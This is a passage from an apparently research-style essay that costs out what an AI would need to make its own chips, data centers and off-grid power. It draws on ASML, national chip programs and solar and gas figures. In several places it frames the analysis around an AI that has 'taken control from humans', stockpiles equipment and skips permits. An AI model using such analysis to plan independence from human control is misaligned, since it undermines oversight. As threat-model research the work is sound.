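| Photoresist | Reacting to very little light while keeping edges sharp | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm |
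| Mask writing | Drawing a pattern that every chip will copy, errors included | IMS Nanofabrication, NuFlare |
| EUV mask inspection | Seeing buried defects, which takes an EUV source of its own | Lasertec |

Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, costs little to make in bulk, but its recipe is a trade secret and its ingredients must be extremely pure. The resist, the mask and the pellicle (a thin film that keeps dust off the mask) must be tuned to work with each other and the scanner, which Ahn says takes decades of accumulated know-how.

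Most of these machines have at least two makers, which suggests that they are easier to design than an EUV scanner. The AI would still need them, because making chips requires etching as well as lithography.

### Using older light several times

Immersion DUV machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. A fab can print features finer than a single exposure allows by splitting one layer's pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn, which is called multiple patterning. Every extra exposure adds etching and deposition steps. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* says immersion machines print 28-nanometer-class chips in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometers with several, but with more alignment errors and fewer working chips. The Korea Herald reports Chinese claims of getting close to 3 nanometers, though most of China's leading-edge production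 is still at around 7.

Using immersion machines instead of EUV might not add much to the cost of the machines themselves. EUV features are about 3.5 times finer than immersion features, so suppose each of the 25 EUV exposures becomes four immersion exposures. Again assuming that machines run at half their rated speed, which is 300 wafers an hour for immersion, the logic fab would need about 18 immersion machines in place of six EUV machines. ASML's non-EUV machines averaged $46 million each in the third quarter of 2026. If immersion machines cost twice that, 18 of them would cost $1.7 billion, about the same as the six EUV machines. The main penalty would be the added etching and deposition, the longer time in the fab and the wasted chips. Four exposures also may not be enough for a 2-nanometer chip.

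An AI making chips for itself could accept this, but a commercial chipmaker would reject it because its rivals could sell the same chip for less.

Immersion machines are easier to build than EUV machines, but still hard. Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing them, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML plans to ship around 130 in 2026. The Chinese machines need more testing and are still far from matching ASML's, and some critical parts come from Japan, according to bin.ua. In June, a month before this news, the forecasting group AI Futures Project predicted that Chinese immersion machines would be introduced commercially in the mid-2030s. That forecast now looks pessimistic, though five machines that still need testing don't prove it wrong.

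### Writing chips with electron beams

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has suggested using electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern directly on the resist with a beam of electrons instead of light. It can draw finer features than EUV, it needs no mask, and the machines are much simpler. But it is extremely slow, because it draws the pattern point by point instead of projecting it all at once. Byrnes argues that people have optimized the chip industry for cost and not for simplicity. An AI rebuilding after a catastrophe would have no competitors, so it could fill square kilometers of warehouse with millions of slow machines.

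He gave no arithmetic, but one can estimate the speed from the electric charge the resist needs. The resist and beam values below are typical of fine work, but either could be several times higher or lower.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Area of a 300-millimeter wafer | 707 cm² |
| Area to expose, at 30% of the wafer | 212 cm² |
| Charge needed, at 100 microcoulombs per cm² | 0.021 coulombs |
| Time with a 10-nanoampere beam | 2.1 million seconds, or 589 hours |
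| Wafers per hour | 0.0017 |
| Machines needed to match one EUV machine at 220 wafers an hour | about 130,000 |

For the electron-beam machines to match the price of one EUV machine as well, each would have to cost about $2,100. A research-grade machine costs around $1 million or more. An AI mass-producing a basic version might get the cost down to $100,000, though this is a guess.

The AI would need about 400,000 machines to handle the whole logic fab's 500,000 critical exposures a month. At $100,000 each, they would cost $40 billion, more than the rest of the fab. If each took up 10 square meters with room for access, they would cover 4 square kilometers, so Byrnes has the scale about right. Electricity is a bigger problem than space, because at 5 kilowatts each the machines would draw 2 GW, two-thirds of all the power in the reference case.

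The argument for electron-beam lithography looks much better if the AI only has to maintain itself. Replacing the worn-out processors in 1 GW of data centers takes about 10,000 logic wafers and 31,000 memory wafers a year. About 27,000 electron-beam machines could pattern the critical layers on all of these wafers. The machines would cost $2.7 billion at $100,000 each, or $27 billion at $1 million each, and would draw about 0.14 GW. Unlike an EUV supply chain, electron-beam lithography can start small and grow one machine at a time.

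A second problem, which more machines wouldn't solve, is how long each wafer takes to write. Each layer takes 589 hours, so 25 layers take 20 months, and the beam would have to stay accurate to about a nanometer for weeks at a time. The AI could instead use 100-millimeter wafers, which have a ninth of the area, and cut the writing time for 25 layers to about 10 weeks. It would need the same number of electron-beam machines, but its etching and deposition machines would have to handle nine times as many wafers.

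Another option is to put many beams in one machine. Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company, designed one with about 65,000 beams to write roughly one wafer an hour. At that speed, 46 machines could do the work of the 27,000. But Mapper went bankrupt in 2018, before any chipmaker used its machines for volume production. Adding beams also increases speed less than proportionally. ASML's 25-beam electron-beam inspection machine is only 10 times as fast as a single-beam model.

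So Byrnes is right that lithography doesn't have to depend on EUV, and dnhkng's claim that nobody can design around it is too strong. But electron beams replace only the scanner and the masks. The AI would still need resist and machines for deposition, etching and inspection, and it would need either DUV machines or more electron beams for the coarser layers.

### What toolmaking would add to the bill

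Nobody publishes the cost of a complete toolmaking industry, so this estimate starts from ASML and scales it.

ASML spent €2.07 billion on property, plant and equipment in 2024 and €1.57 billion in 2025. Ten years at that average comes to about $20 billion, which is a high estimate for its current plant because the company was smaller ten years ago. If its suppliers have the same amount invested in making ASML's parts, the full lithography chain represents about $40 billion of capital.

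The reference case needs ten EUV machines. Building them over three years means about three a year, a sixteenth of ASML's output in 2025. By a common engineering rule of thumb, cost rises with the 0.6 power of capacity, so a plant a sixteenth of the size costs 19% as much as the full-size one, or $8 billion. Lithography accounts for roughly a quarter of fabs' spending on equipment, so the other tool classes add about three times as much, or $24 billion.

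Development is a separate cost. An AI with full designs and working examples would pay mainly for test equipment and failed attempts, while one without them might have to repeat much of the original research. The central estimate of $25 billion is about what ASML spent on research in the seven years to 2025. The high estimate is four times that, to cover the other tool classes.

| Item | Low | Central | High |
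|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography plants and their suppliers | $4 billion | $8 billion | $20 billion |
| Plants for all other chip-making tools | $12 billion | $24 billion | $60 billion |
| Development | $5 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion |
| **Total** | **$21 billion** | **$57 billion** | **$180 billion** |

The low case halves the central cost of the plants. The high case assumes that small plants cost half as much as full-size ones, which could happen if most of ASML's 5,100 suppliers use specialized equipment that doesn't come in a smaller size. The central total is slightly more than the $52 billion for the chip plants themselves, so an AI that made its own tools would pay roughly twice as much for chip production. The supplier figure is the weakest input, and a count of the factories behind a single EUV machine would improve it more than anything else.

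## What countries have paid to make their own chips

The estimates so far add up the prices of machines and plants, plus a sum for development. China, the United States, Japan and the European Union have all paid to make more of their own chips, and what they got for their spending is another guide to the cost. Each started with an economy that already supplied power, steel, chemicals and engineers, which an AI without human suppliers would also have to provide.

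### The trillion-dollar estimate

People often put the price of chip independence at $1 trillion. The figure comes from Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a joint study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers. They divided the world into four regions and estimated what it would cost to add the designers, toolmakers, materials and factories each region would have needed to make all the chips it used in 2019 itself.

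For factories, that means the capital cost of new capacity. For design and equipment, it means 5 to 15 years of research before a new company has anything to sell. The low figures assume one local company for each job, and the high figures assume three.

| Stage | Upfront cost | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed circuit designs | $10–30 billion | $3–10 billion |
| Chip design | $30–95 billion | $10–35 billion |
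| Chip-making equipment | $90–275 billion | $20–60 billion |
| Materials | $15–40 billion | $5–10 billion |
| Factories, including packaging | $755–785 billion | $7–10 billion |
| **Total** | **$900–1,225 billion** | **$45–125 billion** |

So $1 trillion is a fair summary, but it is the cost of filling gaps. The new factories would add only 40% to the capacity the world already had. The US share, $350 billion to $420 billion, leaves out everything the United States already owned, so it isn't the price of a complete chip industry. The study's other trillion-dollar figure, for making all the chips the United States will use in 2030, isn't comparable because it covers ten years and includes running costs.

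The study argued against self-sufficiency and for subsidies of $20 billion to $50 billion, so its sponsors had some reason to make self-sufficiency look expensive. But the total leaves out failed investments, and a real program would have many.

The equipment row provides a rough check on the central estimate of $25 billion for developing chip-making tools. Split evenly among four regions, the row comes to between $23 billion and $69 billion each. Some of those regions already made many of the machines, so $25 billion may be too low for a builder starting with none.

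The world bought $412 billion of chips in 2019. Sales reached $795.6 billion in 2025, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026). If the cost of factories and materials rose in line with sales and the research cost stayed the same, the total would now be $1.6 trillion to $2 trillion. This is a rough update, because sales also rise when prices do, while a factory's cost depends on how many wafers it makes.

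Chip companies spend sums like this anyway. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a follow-up to the 2021 study, projected around $2.3 trillion of private investment. That money expands one shared supply chain, whereas self-sufficiency would require building several.

### China

China has been trying the longest. Its main tool is a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. The government started it in 2014 and added a second phase in 2019 and a third in 2024. Fortune (2024) gives 138.7 billion yuan for the first phase and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) for the third. The second had 204.1 billion yuan, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund... Countering US Pressure*. The three phases together come to 687 billion yuan, or about $95 billion at the 2024 exchange rate. (Asia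 Business Daily gives only 98.7 billion yuan for the first phase, perhaps because the fund raised more after its launch.)

According to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), the first phase of the fund backed 23 companies, including SMIC, which makes China's most advanced logic chips, and the memory maker YMTC. The second phase still favored factories but put more into their suppliers because US restrictions were tightening. The third has turned to equipment, materials, packaging and AI processors. Some of the earlier money was wasted, and Fortune mentions notable failures and corruption scandals.

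The $95 billion leaves out tax breaks, local government money and the companies' own spending. The full amount must be far larger, since China's market for chip-making equipment was worth $55.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Financial News (2026), which cites Deloitte China.

Chinese companies supplied 35% of the equipment used by China's chip industry, up from 25% in 2024 and ahead of an official target of 30%. Their share is above 40% in etching and deposition, according to *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026). China still imports the other 65%, which comes to about $36 billion a year.

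The Chinese government is pushing up the share of chipmaking equipment that is made in China. Chipmakers must show that at least half of the equipment for any new capacity is Chinese, according to a Reuters report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *China targets semiconductor self-sufficiency with ‘50% rule’ imposed on local chipmakers* (2025). Infrastructure Brief reports that officials allow more leeway for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines are scarcer. The national average therefore probably overstates how independent China is at the leading edge.

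SMIC makes its best chips without EUV machines, using equipment it bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. According to Epoch AI, its newest process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm TechInsights examined a Huawei phone chip made this way and expects SMIC to have serious trouble with yield, the share of chips that work.

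Outside estimates of that yield are low. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, LaPedus quotes a consultant who put it at 25% to 46% for SMIC's 7-nanometer class and 15% to 36% for its 5-nanometer class, depending on the chip. If 60% of TSMC's dies work, as assumed in the die count for the reference fab, SMIC would need three to eight times as many wafers to get the same number of working transistors.

Huawei designs China's leading AI processors. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship. About a third of Huawei's processors will depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. Half will use a slower kind of memory, which a Chinese company can supply, and only 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. Huawei's best chip of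 2025 also used logic dies made by Taiwan's TSMC.

Huawei's output is also small compared with the reference case. One gigawatt holds about 400,000 accelerators, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s at the average performance of the chips Nvidia is shipping in 2026. Huawei's whole production for the year, including foreign parts, would supply a little over half of that computing power.

### The United States

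The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and their suppliers and created a tax credit, now worth 35% of capital spending. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, counts $30.9 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects by July 2025. The median award covered 14.2% of a project's capital cost. On a $25 billion factory, that would be $3.6 billion, while the tax credit could be worth up to $8.75 billion.

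Companies pay for the rest. They have announced more than $500 billion of private investment since 2020, according to an industry report covered by Converge Digest, but they can still delay or cancel those plans.

By July 2025 the companies had reported reaching 24 of their 161 milestones, the last of which are due in October 2033. The Department of Commerce had certified one project as complete, a leading-edge logic fab in Arizona. Commerce expects the US share of leading-edge logic production to rise from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030. Much of that capacity will use processes from TSMC and Samsung, so the US is importing some of the skill along with the factories. It still buys its EUV machines from the Netherlands and much of its photoresist from Japan.

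The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) gives funding as one reason some projects ran late. TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab by at least a year, partly because it didn't know what federal funding it would get, and Samsung may have delayed its Texas fab while it waited for an award.

Other delays had little to do with money. TSMC's first Arizona fab slipped by a year because too few workers could install the equipment. Micron moved the opening of its first New York fab from 2028 to 2030, which the county government blamed on shortages of labor and supplies. Intel moved its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand, and said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers. But TSMC has reportedly brought its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027 because of orders for AI chips.

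### Japan

Japan is paying one new company, Rapidus, to go straight to making 2-nanometer chips. Rapidus was founded in 2022 with 7.3 billion yen from Toyota, Sony and other companies. By April 2026 the government had committed up to 2,454 billion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). In June the government invested another 150 billion yen, according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026), bringing the total to about 2.6 trillion yen, or $16 billion. A further 300 billion yen planned for the next fiscal year would raise it to the 2.9 trillion yen the government announced in 2025.

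Private investors have been much more cautious. In February 2026, 32 companies put in 167.6 billion yen, about a fifteenth of the state's commitment.

Rapidus aims to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, more than five years after its founding. So far it has only made prototypes. It builds on a process IBM developed and buys its EUV machines from ASML.

Research and development accounts for 2,354 billion yen (about $15 billion) of the state's money, according to Arab News. This figure helps estimate a cost missing from the reference case, which prices the logic fab but not learning how to run it. Rapidus's example suggests adding about $15 billion for a newcomer, even one with access to another company's process and the world's equipment suppliers. Some of the money probably bought machines that Rapidus will keep using, so it may partly overlap with the price of the fab.

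### The European Union

The EU adopted its own Chips Act in 2023, backed by an estimated 86 billion euros ($96 billion) of investment, according to Belga News Agency's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors*. It aimed for Europe to make at least 20% of the world's advanced chips, by value, by 2030.

*The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), a report by the European Court of Auditors, concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach its target of a 20% share of cutting-edge chip production. The European Commission forecasts that the EU's share of the whole chip supply chain will rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030, EUbusiness reports. Because the forecast covers the whole supply chain and the target covers only cutting-edge production, the gap between 11.7% and 20% is only a rough measure of the shortfall.

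Part of the problem is that the Commission controls little of the money, most of which comes from national governments and companies. A few large projects account for so much of it that one cancellation can spoil the plan. Having ASML gave Europe a head start, but it didn't help much. In 2019 all the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometers was in Taiwan and South Korea.

### Whether money was the limit

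| Program | Money committed | Years so far | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About $95 billion in the national fund, plus much more from other sources | 12 | Chips of the 5- to 7-nanometer class at low yield; 65% of equipment imported |
| United States | $39 billion and a 35% tax credit; over $500 billion announced by companies | 4 | One of 40 supported projects complete by mid-2025 |
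| Japan | About $16 billion from the state | 4 | 2-nanometer prototypes |
| European Union | About $96 billion, public and private | 3 | Forecast share of 11.7% in 2030 |

The usual conclusion from these programs is that chip independence is expensive, but that countries run short of time and skill before they run short of money. China is the best evidence. The 2021 study estimated that independence would cost China $175 billion to $250 billion. At the 2025 rate, China spends that much on equipment every three to five years, yet it still can't make an EUV machine or enough HBM. But much of that spending went on ordinary capacity, and demand has grown since the estimate, so China hasn't simply spent the estimated amount on independence and failed to achieve it.

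The other three programs are weaker evidence. The American delays had mixed causes. Europe's plan is struggling partly because it has too little centrally controlled money, and Japan's could still succeed on schedule. None of the three has tried to replace its foreign suppliers completely, so their results can't show how quickly a builder with unlimited money could replace them.

Buying factories also doesn't remove dependence on small suppliers. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chemicals to South Korea, which had 44% of the world memory market. South Korea bought only about $400 million of these chemicals from Japan each year, but $80 billion of its annual chip exports depended on them. An AI with a full set of fabs could still have to stop production because it lacked an equally cheap material.

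### What would be different for an AI

Intel can't justify a fab without customers, but an AI that wanted chips for itself would be its own customer. It also wouldn't have to match anyone's price, and if it were cut off from the market, it might accept a supplier like SMIC. In 2024 SMIC was reportedly charging 40% to 50% more than TSMC for similar chips, with a yield less than a third of TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*.

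How good the fab has to be depends on what the AI needs it for. If processors last five to seven years, keeping 1 GW of data centers at the same computing power takes the equivalent of 220,000 to 310,000 H100s a year. Huawei's output in 2026 is about three or four times that, and Epoch AI thinks it could reach around 1 million a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. So a chip industry far behind Nvidia could still maintain the reference case, though its chips would use more electricity. However, Huawei's suppliers would still make those chips with a lot of imported equipment.

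Some of the costs of national programs also wouldn't apply to an AI. Varas and colleagues found that a US fab cost 25% to 50% more over ten years than one in Asia, and that 40% to 70% of the difference came from government incentives. A subsidy changes who pays for a factory without changing the labor and materials needed to build it. An AI would also need only one supplier for each job, which points to the low end of the 2021 range. If it had taken control from humans, it wouldn't have to wait for permits either.

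Skill is harder to judge. TSMC had to bring experienced installers from Taiwan to Arizona, while an AI could copy a skill to every robot it had. But it would have to learn the skill first, and some of what fab workers know isn't written down. Each experiment on a complete wafer also takes months, however clever the experimenter is. The same study estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take at least three years and $350 billion, even with the rest of the world's suppliers and engineers available to help.

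Export controls kept EUV machines out of China, but they also gave Chinese toolmakers customers who might otherwise have bought foreign machines. An AI that had lost all its human suppliers would be under a much tighter embargo. It couldn't import 65% of its equipment, as China does. But if it planned ahead, it could stockpile memory, spare parts and whole machines, which would give it more time to learn to make its own. Chinese firms built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect in December 2024, enough by Epoch AI's estimate for 1 million to 2 million Huawei processors.

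An owned base would be in roughly Rapidus's position, using foreign equipment and another company's process. China is partway from that position to a partly closed base, and no country has come close to a fully closed one.

The reference case has no factory for chips other than logic and memory, such as sensors and the chips that control electric power. Robots need many of these chips, which made up about a third of the world's chip spending in 2019. Varas and colleagues put the ten-year cost of an advanced analog fab at $10 billion to $15 billion, including running costs. Building one might therefore add $5 billion to $10 billion to the total cost, and a closed base would probably need more than one.

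## Data centers and the power plants to run them off the grid

Finished chips need a steady supply of electricity and a building that can cool them. Most AI companies get their electricity from a public grid, which people run and repair. The reference case has no grid connection, so it needs 3 GW of its own power plants as well as 1 GW of data centers.

### The price of one gigawatt

Recent estimates of data center costs run from $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, compares the broker Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion with Nvidia's $50 billion to $60 billion. The two differ partly because Bernstein priced an older generation of chips, the GB200, and thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later ones. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* covers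 Nvidia's newest systems, and its estimate is close to Patel's $50 billion.

Some of the confusion comes from two definitions of "a gigawatt". Bernstein's $35 billion per gigawatt buys about 5,900 racks at $5.9 million each, or 169 kilowatts per rack. A GB200 rack draws about 130 kilowatts, and the rest presumably goes to cooling, other equipment and spare capacity, so Bernstein seems to count all the power supplied to the site. Epoch AI's cost model counts only the power of the computing equipment, so its gigawatt covers about 7,700 racks. Mixing the two definitions causes an error of about 30%.

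Epoch AI estimates that owning and running its one-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. At ordinary interest rates, the yearly payments on the hardware would be about 39% of its price if spread over three years and about 19% if spread over seven. If that 20-point difference accounts for the $6 billion gap in yearly cost, the hardware costs about $30 billion.

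The building and its equipment come to about $15 billion, since Bernstein allows $2.5 million per rack for physical infrastructure. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an undated compilation, cites $11.3 billion per gigawatt from the property firm JLL, but that leaves out the extra fittings AI hardware needs. The same compilation gives 40% to 45% of facility cost to electrical systems and 20% to cooling. Applying those shares to a $50 billion data center gives this split:

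| Part | Cost of 1 GW |
|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips | $29 billion |
| Networking | $6 billion |
| Electrical equipment | $6.5 billion |
| Cooling | $3 billion |
| Building, land and the rest | $5.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$50 billion** |

The networking figure is an assumption, at about a sixth of the hardware. The division between hardware and facility is firmer.

Data centers can be built quickly. Epoch AI expected five gigawatt-scale data centers to open in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). xAI aimed to bring the fastest of these, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to that size in 12 months.

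### How often the chips need replacing

Epoch AI's model bases its hardware lifetimes partly on how long companies take to write off their equipment, and its central case works out to five to six years. That is close to the five to seven years AI Impacts gives for a processor. But a company may write off a chip that still works because a newer one does more computation with the same electricity. An AI with nothing better to install would keep running the old chip until it failed.

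The building lasts much longer than the $35 billion of servers and networking inside it, which need replacing every five to seven years. Replacing them costs $5 billion to $7 billion a year at market prices, but an AI with its own fab would pay far less.

An AI that could make better chips might replace the old ones early. Old chips take up space and power that new ones could use better, and the data center building and its power supply together cost roughly $25 billion per gigawatt (see the solar costing below).

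### How many workers one gigawatt could run

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a model of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, assumes a server with eight AI processors that costs $425,000, including its share of the data center. The server draws about 12 kilowatts and performs about 30 petaflop/s, or 30 million billion calculations a second. The paper also uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 1 petaflop/s is probably enough to match the human brain.

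| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Servers in 1 GW (1,000,000 kW ÷ 12 kW) | 83,000 |
| Total computing power (× 30 petaflop/s) | 2.5 million petaflop/s |
| Brains running around the clock, at 1 petaflop/s each | 2.5 million |
| Computing power per worker (1 × 2,000 ÷ 8,760 hours) | 0.23 petaflop/s |
| Human-equivalent workers | 11 million |

The count rises from 2.5 million to 11 million because the AI, like the robots, can work around the clock. The 83,000 servers cost $425,000 each, or $35 billion in total, the same as Bernstein's estimate.

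Carlsmith's plausible range runs from a hundredth of his central figure to a hundred times it, and the number of workers also varies by a factor of 10,000.

| Petaflop/s to match one brain | Workers in 1 GW | Data center cost per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 billion | $32 |
| 0.1 | 110 million | $320 |
| 1 | 11 million | $3,200 |
| 10 | 1.1 million | $32,000 |
| 100 | 110,000 | $320,000 |

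How much mental work one gigawatt could do is the most uncertain part of the reference case. The estimates in the table range from the work of a large country at the top to barely enough to staff a small city at the bottom.

Binder treats Carlsmith's figure as a loose upper bound, because a program built for one task can need far less computing power than a whole brain. But Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which nobody has. Binder also assumes the servers run at their maximum speed. If they averaged 40% of it, the central estimate would fall to 4.4 million workers.

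The robots have to share this computing power. If a million robots work around the clock and each needs 1 petaflop/s, they use 40% of the gigawatt. At 10 petaflop/s each, they would need 4 GW of data centers, more than all the power in the reference case. So 1 GW of data centers is enough for a million robots only if each robot needs less than about 2.5 petaflop/s or carries much of its computing power on board.

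### Gas

A gas turbine burns fuel to spin a generator. A simple-cycle plant turns about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. This raises the share to nearly 60%, but the plant takes longer to build.

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) prices a 627-megawatt combined-cycle plant in West Texas at $2,293 per kilowatt in 2028 dollars, or roughly $2,200 in 2026 dollars. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, by Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, uses $1,319 to $1,600 per kilowatt for large gas plants in 2022 dollars, or about $1,500 to $1,800 in today's dollars.

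A single power plant can't supply electricity all year without interruption. S&P Global allows 2% of the year for breakdowns and 7% for maintenance, 788 hours in all. A data center on the grid can draw on other plants during those hours, but an off-grid one needs spare turbines.

If each turbine supplies 250 megawatts and the operator services one at a time, a 1 GW site needs four turbines plus spares. With one spare, the site would be short of power for about 260 hours a year, and with two, for about 15 hours. Buying six turbines instead of four raises the cost to $3.3 billion for 1 GW. A larger site needs fewer spares per gigawatt. A 3 GW site needs twelve turbines, and with three spares it would be short of power for about 30 hours a year, at a total cost of about $8.2 billion.

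The wait for turbines is a bigger problem than their price. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a turbine arrives three years after it is ordered and that 30% of the construction work remains to be done after it arrives. On those assumptions, a combined-cycle plant takes about four years from the turbine order to completion. They also cite reports of waits longer than five years, and a five-year wait would raise the total to about six years.

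Elon Musk's xAI avoided the wait by using mobile turbines, and had its first Memphis data center running in a few months. Companies can also rent generators for more than $300 per megawatt-hour, according to North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*. At that rate, 1 GW costs $2.6 billion a year, more than the purchase price of 1 GW of combined-cycle turbines. But a gigawatt of AI data centers rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so even expensive electricity can be worth buying.

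A gas plant also needs a steady supply of fuel. Generating 3 GW at 55% efficiency takes about 0.4% of US gas production, which costs about $670 million a year at the average industrial price Newkirk and colleagues use. An owned or partly closed base could buy that gas. A closed base would need its own wells, pipelines and processing plants, and it would have to keep drilling new wells, because a shale well loses more than half its output in its first year or so.

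### Data centers that already power themselves

Companies have announced far more off-grid power than they have built. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 59 US data centers with about 90 GW of combined capacity plan to generate power on site. Only 12 of the projects tracked by the risk firm Occam Edge, totaling 10.6 GW, would use on-site power as their main supply. Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* says that even the companies pushing hardest for off-grid projects eventually want a grid connection. Earlier in 2026, Latitude Media found few, if any, completed off-grid projects at gigawatt scale.

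The record so far is mixed:

- **Colossus 1.** The xAI site in Memphis started off the grid on gas turbines and has since connected to it. Colossus 2 also uses gas turbines.
- **Abilene, Texas.** Axios says this site, built for OpenAI, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment.
- **Project Jupiter, New Mexico.** The state's top land official rejected the pipeline meant to supply fuel cells at this 2.5 GW campus, which could delay it for years.
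- **Virginia.** A small off-grid data center lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on diesel generators.

An AI that had taken over wouldn't need a permit for the pipeline, but it would still have to build the pipeline. The Abilene and Virginia failures were mechanical, and an AI could have mechanical failures too. These are early projects, though, and engineers may well fix most of the faults.

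Latitude Media also quotes the head of Intersect Power, who says that two of the company's sites in the Texas panhandle, one of them 3 GW, could run entirely off the grid on gas, wind and solar. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes a much smaller off-grid solar project, a trial system by the data center company Crusoe and two partners that can power smaller data centers.

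### Solar with batteries

Solar panels need no fuel, so they suit an AI that has lost its suppliers. But an AI that runs day and night needs panels rated for much more power than it uses, and enough batteries to keep it running until morning.

The **capacity factor** is a plant's average output as a share of its maximum. S&P Global uses 28.4% for sun-tracking panels in West Texas, so 1 GW of panels produces 6.8 GWh on an average day. The calculation below assumes that 60% of the electricity passes through batteries, which lose 10% of what they take in.

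| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Electricity needed a day (1 GW × 24 hours) | 24 GWh |
| Generation needed, including battery losses | 25.6 GWh |
| Panels needed on an average day (25.6 ÷ 6.8) | 3.8 GW |
| Panels with a margin for winter and cloud | 6 GW |
| Batteries for 15 hours of darkness | 17 GWh |
| Cost of panels, at $1,065 per kilowatt | $6.4 billion |
| Cost of batteries, at $140 per kilowatt-hour | $2.4 billion |
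| **Total** | **$8.8 billion** |

The 6 GW and 17 GWh come from modeling by the energy think tank Ember. According to Carbon Brief, the modeling used real weather data and showed that this combination could supply a constant 1 GW in Muscat, Oman, for 99% of the hours in a year. Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) finds that 5 kW of panels and 17 kWh of batteries are enough to supply a steady 1 kW on an average day in Las Vegas.

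The panel price is S&P Global's, converted to 2026 dollars. The battery price is for a large four-hour system in 2025, from Dardour and Zamora's 2026 report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). That price had fallen by nearly 30% in a year. American buyers may pay more. Ember's similar figure of $125 doesn't carry over directly to the United States because of tariffs and domestic content rules, according to pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025). S&P Global's battery price works out at about $200, which would add $1 billion to the total.

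A real project announced in January 2025 by Masdar, a state-owned company in Abu Dhabi, costs less, at about $6 billion for 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries. The International Renewable Energy Agency puts the cost of the plant's constant 1 GW supply at about $70 per megawatt-hour, pv magazine reports. The site is very sunny, and the developer can buy Chinese equipment without US tariffs.

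S&P Global's article puts the 20-year cost of supplying 627 megawatts at $2.9 billion for gas and $6.2 billion for solar. Construction alone costs $1.4 billion for gas and $4.9 billion for solar, based on multiplying the article's capacities by its prices per kilowatt. Its solar design therefore costs about $7,500 per firm kilowatt in 2026 dollars, a little less than the $8,800 given above, because it has fewer panels and smaller batteries.

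### Why published comparisons disagree

S&P Global finds that solar power with batteries costs $130 per megawatt-hour in West Texas, against $61 for gas. But pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports that firm solar in sunny regions costs $54 to $82, less than the $100 or more for new gas plants worldwide.

West Texas has some of the cheapest gas in the world, which explains much of the difference for gas. For solar, equipment prices and interest rates matter a great deal. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, raising the discount rate (the yearly return investors require) from 3% to 12% nearly doubles the cost of solar power, from 13 to 26 cents per kilowatt-hour, because almost all the cost comes at the start and the builder waits years to earn it back. An AI building for itself wouldn't pay interest to a bank, but it would give up whatever else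 it could have built with the same materials and labor. For estimating capital costs, the price of the equipment is the better guide.

### The last few percent

The 6 GW design would run short of power in a long spell of bad weather. On a very overcast day the panels might produce a quarter of their average, or about 10 GWh, which is 14 GWh too little. Enough extra batteries to cover one such day would cost $1.9 billion, and enough to cover three in a row would cost nearly $6 billion. Those batteries would sit unused for most of the year.

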